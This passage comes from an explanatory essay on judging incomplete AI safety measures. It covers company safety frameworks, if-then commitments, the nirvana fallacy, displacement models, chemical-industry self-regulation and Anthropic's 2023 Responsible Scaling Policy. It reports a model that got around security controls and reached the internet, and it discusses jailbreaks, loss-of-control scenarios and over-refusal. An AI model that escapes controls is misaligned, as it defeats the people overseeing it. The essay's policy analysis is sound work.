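# How to judge incomplete safety measures by AI companies

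## What AI companies promise, and what a promise can be compared with

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers of the most capable AI models have adopted safety measures against severe harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. Many of these measures are voluntary. Many are also partial safeguards, meaning that they lower some risk from an AI system but leave the total risk above what critics, or the companies themselves, call acceptable.

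People who worry about the same risks disagree about how to treat incomplete safety measures. Some think it is a mistake to reject a measure for being imperfect, because imperfect restraint still lowers risk. Others fear that a weak standard, once accepted, will become the lasting norm (entrenchment) or lower the chance that anyone adopts a stronger one (displacement). Much of the dispute depends on what people compare the measure with, which they often leave unstated.

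### Kinds of measure

Technical safeguards act on a model or on the computers that run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing (running it in a closed-off computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

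A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

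An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The threshold, or "tripwire", in his example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model) so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer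 that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, since that would mean asking novices to build a weapon. Developers mostly set easier tasks, such as answering biology questions, and reason that a model that does badly on those could hardly replace an expert adviser. To leave a margin for error, they can act when test results suggest that a model is close to the tripwire. Karnofsky sees the format as a compromise between people who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who doubt it will ever come, since the doubters can expect that little beyond testing will be required.

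Company frameworks follow this pattern unevenly. All twelve in METR's comparison describe safeguards on deployment, but only nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Meta wrote that it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's framework sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which is a good deal looser. (METR made its comparison before Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026.)

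Other measures concern who may use a model, for what, and when. A limit on use rules out certain purposes; Anthropic, for example, ruled out two military uses of its model Claude. In a restricted release, a company delays general access to a model or offers it only to chosen users. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as relayed by the personal blog Tech Trenches in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Companies also pause development. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026. It also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Companies make pledges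 to governments as well. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since.

### Five yardsticks

The most demanding comparison is with an ideal level of safety, at which the remaining risk would be acceptable whatever anyone else did. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies something like this standard to Anthropic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), arguing that getting the risk "very small" would take many years of slowdown. A six-week delay falls far short of that. This comparison shows how much danger remains, but not whether the delay was worth having.

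To judge a measure's effect, one has to ask what would have happened without it. Amodei's general case for building AI carefully relies on the same comparison. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that people can change the size of the risk by what they do, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to. But nobody observes the world without the measure. As a Tech Trenches post complains, no outsider saw the original November date for Anthropic's training run, and no outsider will see the run begin. The same post also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is decent evidence of a delay, but much weaker evidence of how much risk the delay removed.

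A safeguard can also be compared with the strongest measure that was feasible, either for the company alone or for companies and governments together. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He may think the longer wait is feasible only if rivals must observe it too. In that case, 14 days could be close to the best that one company can do alone but still far below what a law could achieve.

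Comparison with competitors is easier, because much of the evidence is public. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point about how far the delay might set Anthropic back, but it has little bearing on whether the delay was long enough. Even if every company is careless, the least careless one will look good in such a comparison.

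The last standard for judging a company's safety measures is what the company promised. This comparison requires no estimate of risk, only the text of the promise and a record of what the company did. But the result depends heavily on the wording. In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols". It is hard to see how the company could break that promise except by doing nothing.

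### The same filter, judged five ways

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds that its new model can help novices with biological weapons, and adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests. In tests, determined users get dangerous help in 400 of every 1,000 attempts without the filter and in 50 with it. Biosecurity experts regard 1 in 1,000 as the most that anyone should accept. The developer could have afforded a second filter that reads whole conversations instead of single requests, and the two together would have reduced the number to 10. Two rival companies sell equally capable models that give dangerous help in 200 and 300 of every 1,000 attempts. The developer had promised in its safety framework that the number would be no more than 100 before release.

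| Yardstick | Successes per 1,000 attempts, to set against 50 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal level of safety | 1 | Far too weak |
| No filter | 400 | A large improvement |
| Best that was feasible | 10 | Weaker than it had to be |
| Competitors | 200 and 300 | Better than both |
| The developer's own promise | At most 100 | Promise kept |

All five verdicts are true, but someone who reports only one can make the filter look like a scandal or an achievement. If the developer had promised 20 instead of 100, it would have broken its promise, even though the filter and the danger would be the same. Judging companies only by their promises is hardest on those that promised most, and it lets a company improve its record by promising less.

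The figure of 400 may also be the wrong baseline. If the people whom the filter stops turn to the weaker of the two rivals, they will succeed there in 300 attempts out of 1,000, and the filter will have prevented 100 successes instead of 350. Marginal risk is based on this idea. It is the risk a company adds to what would exist anyway because of other companies. But if the developer would not have released the model without a filter, then the filter made the release possible, and the right comparison is with a world in which this model helped nobody.

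Real frameworks also differ in their choice of baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's considers harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model might therefore stay below Meta's threshold because a rival's model already gives the same help, whereas rivals' releases since 2021 should make no difference to whether a model meets OpenAI's.

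### Demsetz's nirvana approach

The best-known account of how a comparison with an ideal goes wrong is the economist Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Demsetz complained that much policy economics treated the choice as one between an ideal norm and an existing, imperfect arrangement. People who take this "nirvana approach" look for discrepancies between the two and, when they find some, "deduce that the real is inefficient" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). Demsetz wanted economists to compare real, imperfect arrangements with one another. Later writers call the error the nirvana fallacy.

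Demsetz mainly criticized a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, which argued that free enterprise invests too little in invention and concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, should finance research. Demsetz found three fallacies in the argument.

One is that the grass is always greener on the other side: Arrow inferred from the faults of the market that government would do better, without properly examining government. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens this to a judge at a skating contest who watches the first of two skaters and hands the prize to the second, unseen. (Arrow did discuss some problems with government near the end of his paper. Demsetz's complaint was that the discussion did not lead him to reconsider.)

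The fallacy of the free lunch is to treat the ideal as if it cost nothing to reach. Arrow observed that the economy lacked markets in "commodity options", contracts under which a seller delivers goods only if a named event occurs. Such contracts would let inventors pass their risks to people more willing to bear them. Demsetz replied that if running such a market costs more than people gain by shifting the risk, it isn't inefficient for the market not to exist. Similarly, mining isn't inefficient just because miners leave some iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig out. The Fraser Institute's chapter goes further and calls the absence of many such options "a market success". That claim needs evidence that the costs exceed the gains, which Demsetz had only supposed.

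The remaining fallacy is to assume that people could be different. Insured people take less care, which economists call moral hazard, so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Arrow counted these gaps in coverage as a shortfall. Demsetz saw moral hazard as an ordinary cost, like that of employees who shirk when their employer is not looking. He thought it made no sense to judge insurance by comparing it with a world where people never behave that way.

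Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, looks for the same errors in proposals to regulate AI. Zhang argues that some commentators demand human oversight because machines err, without asking whether humans err less. Others prefer government control because companies seek profit, but don't ask whether governments have the expertise. Zhang's example of the free lunch error is Article 4 of China's interim rules on generative AI, which in Zhang's reading sets a zero-risk standard and leaves out what users lose when chatbots refuse too much. Zhang finds the error of assuming that people could be different in proposals to legally require language models to tell the truth, which overlook the careless statements in the human writing the models learn from. Zhang says the essay challenges the reasoning behind such proposals, not their conclusions.

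Much of this is sound, but one step is open to Demsetz's own objection. Zhang expects companies under enough market pressure to keep making their systems less risky voluntarily, and says that self-regulation works especially well where users can see the improvement. Users can see that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but safety frameworks mostly deal with things users cannot see, such as how well a company guards its model weights or whether it tested the model for help with weapons before releasing it.

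### Where the charge of perfectionism applies

Applying the nirvana approach to a company's safeguard means treating it as worthless because it falls short of an ideal that was not available. "Perfectionism trap" is a plain label for this error, not an established term with a known source. In the invented case, a critic makes this error by calling the filter useless because 50 is more than 1, forgetting the 350 successes that it may have prevented. It is not a mistake to say only that 50 is still too many. Demsetz himself accepted using an ideal as a standard, provided that people measure every practical alternative against it and choose the one that comes closest.

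In practice, it is easy to slip from calling a voluntary commitment insufficient to calling it meaningless. An unnamed reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected to a section headed "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". The reader agreed that binding law would be much stronger, and that policies like Anthropic's would probably not prevent bad outcomes even if companies followed them perfectly. But the reader complained that critics who greet a company's commitment with "eh that didn't mean anything anyway" give companies little reason to make the next one. The reader added that a company that breaks such a commitment looks untrustworthy to its employees and to regulators and may face claims of deceptive advertising. Another reader sympathised but worried about how long the next step would take. Calling voluntary commitments insufficient is not a fallacy, provided that legislators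 could really pass binding law. Saying that a commitment "didn't mean anything" is a different claim, and the consequences the reader listed are a fair answer to it.

Comparing a safeguard with a stronger one that was feasible, or with the company's own promise, is not perfectionism. Lifland calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and, if China will not agree, resume as slowly as the race allows. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of them is wrong about what governments and companies could be brought to do. That is a question of fact, and calling Lifland a perfectionist does not answer it. A company that calls a stronger safeguard infeasible should also show its figures, because it usually knows more than its critics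 about the costs and has a commercial interest in the answer.

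## How an incomplete safeguard could help, and how it could do harm

The filter in the invented case lowered risk directly, by blocking dangerous answers. A safeguard may also affect what its developer learns, which laws pass and how freely people use the model. Most disagreement about partial safeguards is about these indirect effects.

### The case for partial safeguards

1. A partial safeguard that works lowers some risk now, whatever happens later.
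2. The people who build and run it gain skills that stronger safeguards will also require.
3. It shows regulators what companies can do, and at what cost.
4. Once several companies have adopted it, people come to expect it of the others.

If all four premises are true, companies should adopt partial safeguards when nothing stronger is available, and people who want more should welcome them as a start.

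Few people dispute the first premise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) addresses the others in detail from an insider's perspective. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so he has a stake in the answer. He says he had three goals for safety frameworks in 2023. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, because missing a standard they had published would embarrass them. He also wanted them to try out practices that regulators could later require, and he hoped for wider agreement about which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them. In his view, none of these goals depends on ironclad promises.

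Karnofsky's example of a skill that partial safeguards can build is defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. He believes that for a few dangerous uses, Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without something very like its policy. Much of the work was organisational. Staff had to run filters inside the live product, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. These things are hard to learn without doing them. But he compares Anthropic only with his own idea of what it would have done otherwise, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. His account makes it plausible that partial safeguards build skill, but gives little evidence of how much risk that skill removes.

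On regulation, he hoped that if politicians cared a lot about AI risk, they would treat voluntary practices as a minimum. If they cared little, the practices might be the best anyone could get. He leaves out the case that worries critics most, in which politicians treat the practices as the most they should require.

Karnofsky also prefers modest measures to demanding ones because he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He argues that burdensome demands that achieve little can take safety staff away from more important work, lead people to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and turn people against safety work. This is a good argument against badly chosen demands, but a weaker one against burdensome demands that achieve a lot. He grants that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

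### The case against

1. People have limited time and political influence, and they turn to other problems once a measure seems to have dealt with this one (displacement).
2. Companies build their products and habits around the weak standard, so that changing it later costs more and takes longer (entrenchment).
3. Outsiders see that a safeguard exists, cannot judge how good it is, and believe the system to be safer than it is.
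4. Because the system seems safer, companies and users take more risks with it.

None of these premises requires the safeguard to be useless, so a safeguard that lowers risk directly may still raise it overall. Safetywashing is the extreme case. It means presenting an activity as a contribution to safety when it does little or nothing to reduce risk, so there is little or no direct benefit to offset the harm.

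There is also reason to expect that companies will often choose the wrong partial safeguards. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Redwood Research, which studies how to limit harm from untrustworthy AI systems, distinguishes between kinds of pressure on a company. If employees who understand the risks can bargain with their employer, they will ask for whatever removes the most risk for a given burden on the company. But a company that wants to satisfy the public, a regulator or poorly informed staff will look for the least burdensome way to do so, which may do little for safety.

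The same essay gives an example of false assurance. Its author expects AI companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk per year of AI systems taking control from people, which no government would knowingly permit. If a law set a maximum risk and companies' assessments came in below it, the author would therefore almost certainly conclude that the assessments were wrong. The worry is that regulators who cannot check an assessment may become less vigilant because of it. This worry doesn't depend on the exact risk figure, which is one person's estimate and which many would call far too high.

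### How much displacement is too much

Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe is 10% with no safeguard, 8% with a partial one and 2% under a strong law. Without the partial safeguard, the law has a 30% chance of passing. The expected risk is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%.

If companies adopt the partial safeguard and the law's chance of passing stays at 30%, the expected risk falls to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 8%, or 6.2%. Displacement reduces this gain. If the safeguard cut the law's chance of passing to about 6.7%, the expected risk would be back at 7.6%. The safeguard therefore lowers the expected risk unless it cuts the law's chance of passing by more than three-quarters.

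A much smaller fall in the law's chances can cancel the benefit of a weaker safeguard. If the safeguard only reduces the risk to 9.5%, a fall from 30% to about 25% is enough.

| Risk with the partial safeguard | Expected risk if the law's chance stays at 30% | Chance of the law at which the safeguard stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 9% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 9.5% | 7.25% | 25.3% |

In general, let p be the chance of the strong law without the partial safeguard. Let the risk be r₀ with no measure, r₁ with the partial one and s under the law. The largest fall in the law's chances that the safeguard can bear is

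(1 − p) × (r₀ − r₁) / (r₁ − s).

The factor (1 − p) means that the more likely a law is to pass, the less a safeguard can reduce its chances before doing more harm than good. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the safeguard that reduces risk to 8% still lowers overall risk as long as it cuts that chance by less than about 23 percentage points. If the law has an 80% chance, the limit is less than 7 points. The case against a voluntary measure is therefore poor when no law is likely, and improves as legislators get closer to passing something stronger.

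The safeguard could also make the law more likely to pass, as the third premise in favour of partial safeguards implies. If it raised the law's chances from 30% to 40%, the expected risk would fall to 5.6%. Whether a safeguard helps or hurts a law's chances can't be calculated, but the laws that followed the White House AI pledges of 2023 are some evidence.

Entrenchment can do harm even if the strong law is certain to come, by delaying it. Suppose the risk is 1% a year with no safeguard, 0.8% with the partial one and 0.2% under the law. If the law arrives after five years, the risks over ten years add up to about 6% without the partial safeguard and 5% with it. But if the safeguard delays the law by 20 months, the total rises back to 6%, which cancels the safeguard's benefit.

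Extra risk-taking is the easiest harm to calculate. If risk grows in proportion to how much people use a system, 25% more use raises a risk of 8% back to 10%. For the safeguard that only cuts the risk to 9.5%, a little over 5% more use is enough. More use could mean more users, more sensitive tasks or less supervision. This calculation leaves out the benefits of the extra use.

### Usefulness and feasibility

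Someone who campaigns for safety measures has to weigh how much a proposal would lower risk in practice if adopted (its usefulness) against how likely companies or governments are to adopt it (its feasibility). More useful proposals are often less feasible, because companies resist the measures that burden them most. In the first example above, the strong law would lower risk by 8 percentage points and has a 30% chance of passing, so its expected reduction is 2.4 points. The partial safeguard would lower risk by 2 points and is nearly certain to be adopted.

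These figures alone are not enough to choose a cause. If companies are going to adopt the partial safeguard anyway, campaigning for it achieves nothing, whereas raising the law's chances by 5 points lowers expected risk by 0.3 points even with the safeguard in place. If the companies are still undecided and the campaigner cannot affect the law's chances, only campaigning for the safeguard can reduce risk.

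Feasibility depends on more than cost. Redwood Research also mentions how easy a demand is to understand, which groups like it and how well outsiders can verify it. Some measures are both useful and feasible. Protecting model weights from thieves, for example, reduces a serious risk and also protects the company's property. Feasibility can also change, since politicians who see a convincing demonstration of danger may accept what they rejected a year earlier. People who only propose what companies will accept today may have nothing ready when that happens.

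### Does each bit of effort help?

Many of these disagreements depend on how the chance of avoiding disaster changes with effort. If it rises in a straight line, each additional unit of effort helps equally. If it follows a steep S-shaped curve, small improvements to a bad situation are worth almost nothing.

Let effort run from 0 to 10. On the straight line, the chance of success is effort divided by 10. For the S-shaped (logistic) curve, take a midpoint of 8 and a slope of 2:

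success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (effort − 8))).

| Effort | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 60% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% |

Moving from 2 to 4 adds 20 percentage points on the straight line and about 0.03 on the curve. Someone who thinks the curve is right can agree that a safeguard doubles the effort and still consider it nearly worthless.

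The phrase "logistic success curve" goes back at least to *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Amber, an investor in a fictional company building drones to buy and sell goods, asks Coral, a security expert, to give its careless founder a few tips. Amber says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. A project that started with a 15% chance would be on the steep part of the curve, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

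Coral argues in the MIRI dialogue that the curve would be steep because an attacker needs only one hole, so a secure system has to be robust in every part that an attacker can reach. Suppose a system has 20 parts and is secure only if all of them hold. Raising each part's reliability from 50% to 70% increases the chance that the whole system holds from 0.0001% to 0.08%, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases that chance from 12% to 36%.

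Karnofsky rejects this view for AI. He hopes that safety frameworks will improve matters in small steps, and he doesn't think disaster is nearly certain without far better safety measures than anyone is on track to have.

How much harm a partial safeguard prevents probably depends on the risk. Many separate people might ask an AI system about weapons, most of them not very persistent, so a filter that turns away half of them could prevent about half the harm. It would do less against persistent users. If a filter fails in 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through. Keeping control of an AI system much more capable than its developers could be closer to Coral's case, since one escape might be enough. Someone can therefore consistently believe that partial safeguards help a great deal against misuse and very little against loss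 of control.

Even on the steep curve, the value of a safeguard depends on what other people will do later. If they are going to add 4 units of effort, moving from 2 to 4 now means ending at 8 instead of 6, with a 50% chance instead of 1.8%. The value also depends on how certain we are about the curve. If someone is 90% confident that the midpoint is 8 but gives a 10% chance that it is 3, the same move adds about 7.6 percentage points by their estimate, nearly all of it from the possibility that the midpoint is 3. Dismissing a small improvement therefore requires being very sure that the situation is hopeless, and sure that nobody will build on the improvement.

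### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could raise expected harm even if they work as intended. They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her get higher. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would only delay her fall, and a fall from higher up may kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

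Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at the first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

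The conclusion is that people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because a lock, for example, doesn't obviously help make burglars more dangerous. They offer the argument partly as a puzzle for anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant, since that person must say which premise is false.

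Optimists can deny the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than danger. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because rarer disasters come later, when AI is more powerful. The philosophers doubt that safety can keep up, because every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety also requires ever finer control, whereas doing damage requires none. If AI helped to keep safety and danger in balance, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse in safety could cause a disaster.

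Another reply is that people could soften the fall, which would undermine the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same obstacles apply, and that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, "could be a great idea".

The philosophers use "holism" for replies that look beyond the first failure. One is that a worse first failure might teach people more, and another is that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The philosophers respond that their reasoning applies to each new climb as much as to the first, and that the benefits are too speculative to gamble on. A harder case for them is a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If only the village can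 be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but one should clearly still save it. They accept this but say that AI may be different, because disaster is not certain and a small one, like the loss of the village, might prompt people to protect themselves against a larger one. They admit that this makes the overall effect of safety measures complicated.

The first premise is hard to satisfy. Suppose that without a safeguard a failure is certain and causes 100 units of harm, and that with the safeguard any failure would cause 200. The safeguard still reduces expected harm if it lowers the chance of ever having a failure below 50%. The third premise matters only if an early failure would have stopped or slowed the development of AI. If AI companies would carry on after 10,000 deaths, then going without safeguards means suffering the early disaster and probably the later one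 too. There is some reason to think that failures do slow companies down, since OpenAI paused in September 2026 after a far smaller failure than the ones the argument is about. But nobody knows how governments would respond to a large one.

The argument is also a problem for people who reject partial safeguards because they want stronger ones. It implies that a strong safeguard that delayed failure without preventing it would be even worse. The argument supports limiting the power of AI instead, and the philosophers mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. They also describe how extra risk-taking might work. If AI seems safe, it could attract more funding, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. They cite no evidence that this has happened.

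### Evidence from the chemical industry

Economists have studied displacement for longer in environmental policy. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how companies can deter consumers from political action by restraining themselves voluntarily, given that consumers face a cost to take such action. They tested part of the model on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases when the threat grew. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves because they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their restraint stopped any particular law.

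Voluntary measures that deter a law can still leave the public better off. Suppose a campaign would cost the public 10 and the resulting law would be worth 15, a net gain of 5. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 6, the law would add only 9, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost, and the public gains 6 instead of 5. In this example, deterring the law does harm only if people overestimate the companies' measures. If they believe the measures are worth 6 when they are really worth 2, they call off the campaign and end up with 2 instead of 5.

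In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) modelled a company that improves its behaviour to head off a future policy, and concluded that whether society gains depends on which policy instruments the regulator has. Voluntary restraint can also lead to stricter law. Innes and Sam (2008) mention that companies which cut pollution voluntarily may discourage lobbying for tighter standards, or may encourage tighter standards that raise their rivals' costs. Raising rivals' costs could also be a motive in AI, where a company that already delays its own models has a commercial reason to want a law that makes everyone wait.

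*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known test of a voluntary programme without penalties. It examines Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association set up in October 1989. The public's opinion of the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The share of people with a favourable view fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Since most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, even careful ones suffered.

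All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt Responsible Care, which included over 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but didn't specify what results to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

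King and Lenox write that such a programme might work anyway, because executives could shame laggards in meetings, new norms could spread, and companies could learn good practices from one another. They add that it might fail, because poor performers could join to hide their record and members could adopt the code on paper without doing the work. The programme could also be a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, so that outsiders cannot tell which ones deserve pressure. After an accident, a company might cite its membership to argue that it had not been negligent.

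To see which account was right, they compared members with non-members and examined how the programme affected behaviour. They concluded that companies can act opportunistically even under strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. This counts against the premise that partial measures create norms, at least where nobody enforces them.

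A weak standard can become stronger. A reply to the research in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that the industry had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that later work with Lenox and a colleague found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals.

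King also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. If the industry had become safer, the public had good reason to worry less. But if the reassurance came before the improvement, as the earlier study suggests it might have, the programme was reducing the pressure that had made companies act. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of government regulation the most obvious pressure for self-regulation.

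Parts of this apply well to AI. AI companies also share a reputation and write their own codes, which leave them discretion. Google DeepMind's 2024 option to "implement additional protocols" instead of pausing is about as loose as a promise to reduce waste by an unstated amount. A code could hide poor performance more easily in AI, because nobody can measure how much catastrophic risk a company produced last year the way researchers can count a factory's toxic releases.

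King and Lenox draw on an older theory that voluntary cooperation is easier in small groups, where one or two members may care enough about the shared benefit to contribute more than their share. By that reasoning, the dozen AI companies with safety frameworks should find cooperation easier than 180 chemical companies did. But AI companies may also have less time, which is a bigger difference. Responsible Care could begin badly and improve over more than a decade because the harm from any one year of weak standards was limited. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot count on AI safety frameworks having the same chance to improve.

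The US nuclear power industry went further than the chemical companies. Its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. An AI industry body could share its findings in the same way, but a shutdown order would require a regulator with the legal power to issue one.

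## The 2023 dispute over Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Hardly anyone claimed the policy was sufficient, but within weeks people who largely agreed about the dangers of AI were arguing over whether it would lead to stronger rules or obstruct them.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level from ASL-2 up required containment measures for training or storing a model, and deployment measures before anyone used it.

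| Level | The model's abilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful (Anthropic put its model Claude 2 here) | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat and that makes theft expensive for states; world-class experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail |
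| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model. In the meantime, it would test for ASL-3 abilities every three months and whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold. It set the tests to trigger below the level of ability that worried it, to get an early warning. The provisional test for acting alone had five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a simple worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

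If a model reached the threshold and the ASL-3 containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the containment measures were ready. Anthropic summed this up as a commitment to pause scaling (making models more capable) or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic withdrew the commitment to pause in February 2026.

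Under the policy, Anthropic could not generally use competition as an excuse to break its commitments. It wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own dangerous model acceptable, and it left other companies' language models out of the baseline for measuring risk. But it allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help stop it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

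Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach. A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended a broader escape clause, a provision that lets a company lower its safeguards if competitors do not adopt similar ones. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones raced ahead. It suggested that a developer could, in some scenarios, keep scaling if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, whereas ordinary competitors might be enough under METR's.

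METR also wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and protection against rushed changes to them. Anthropic let its own board change its commitments after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the board's members.

### The supporters' arguments

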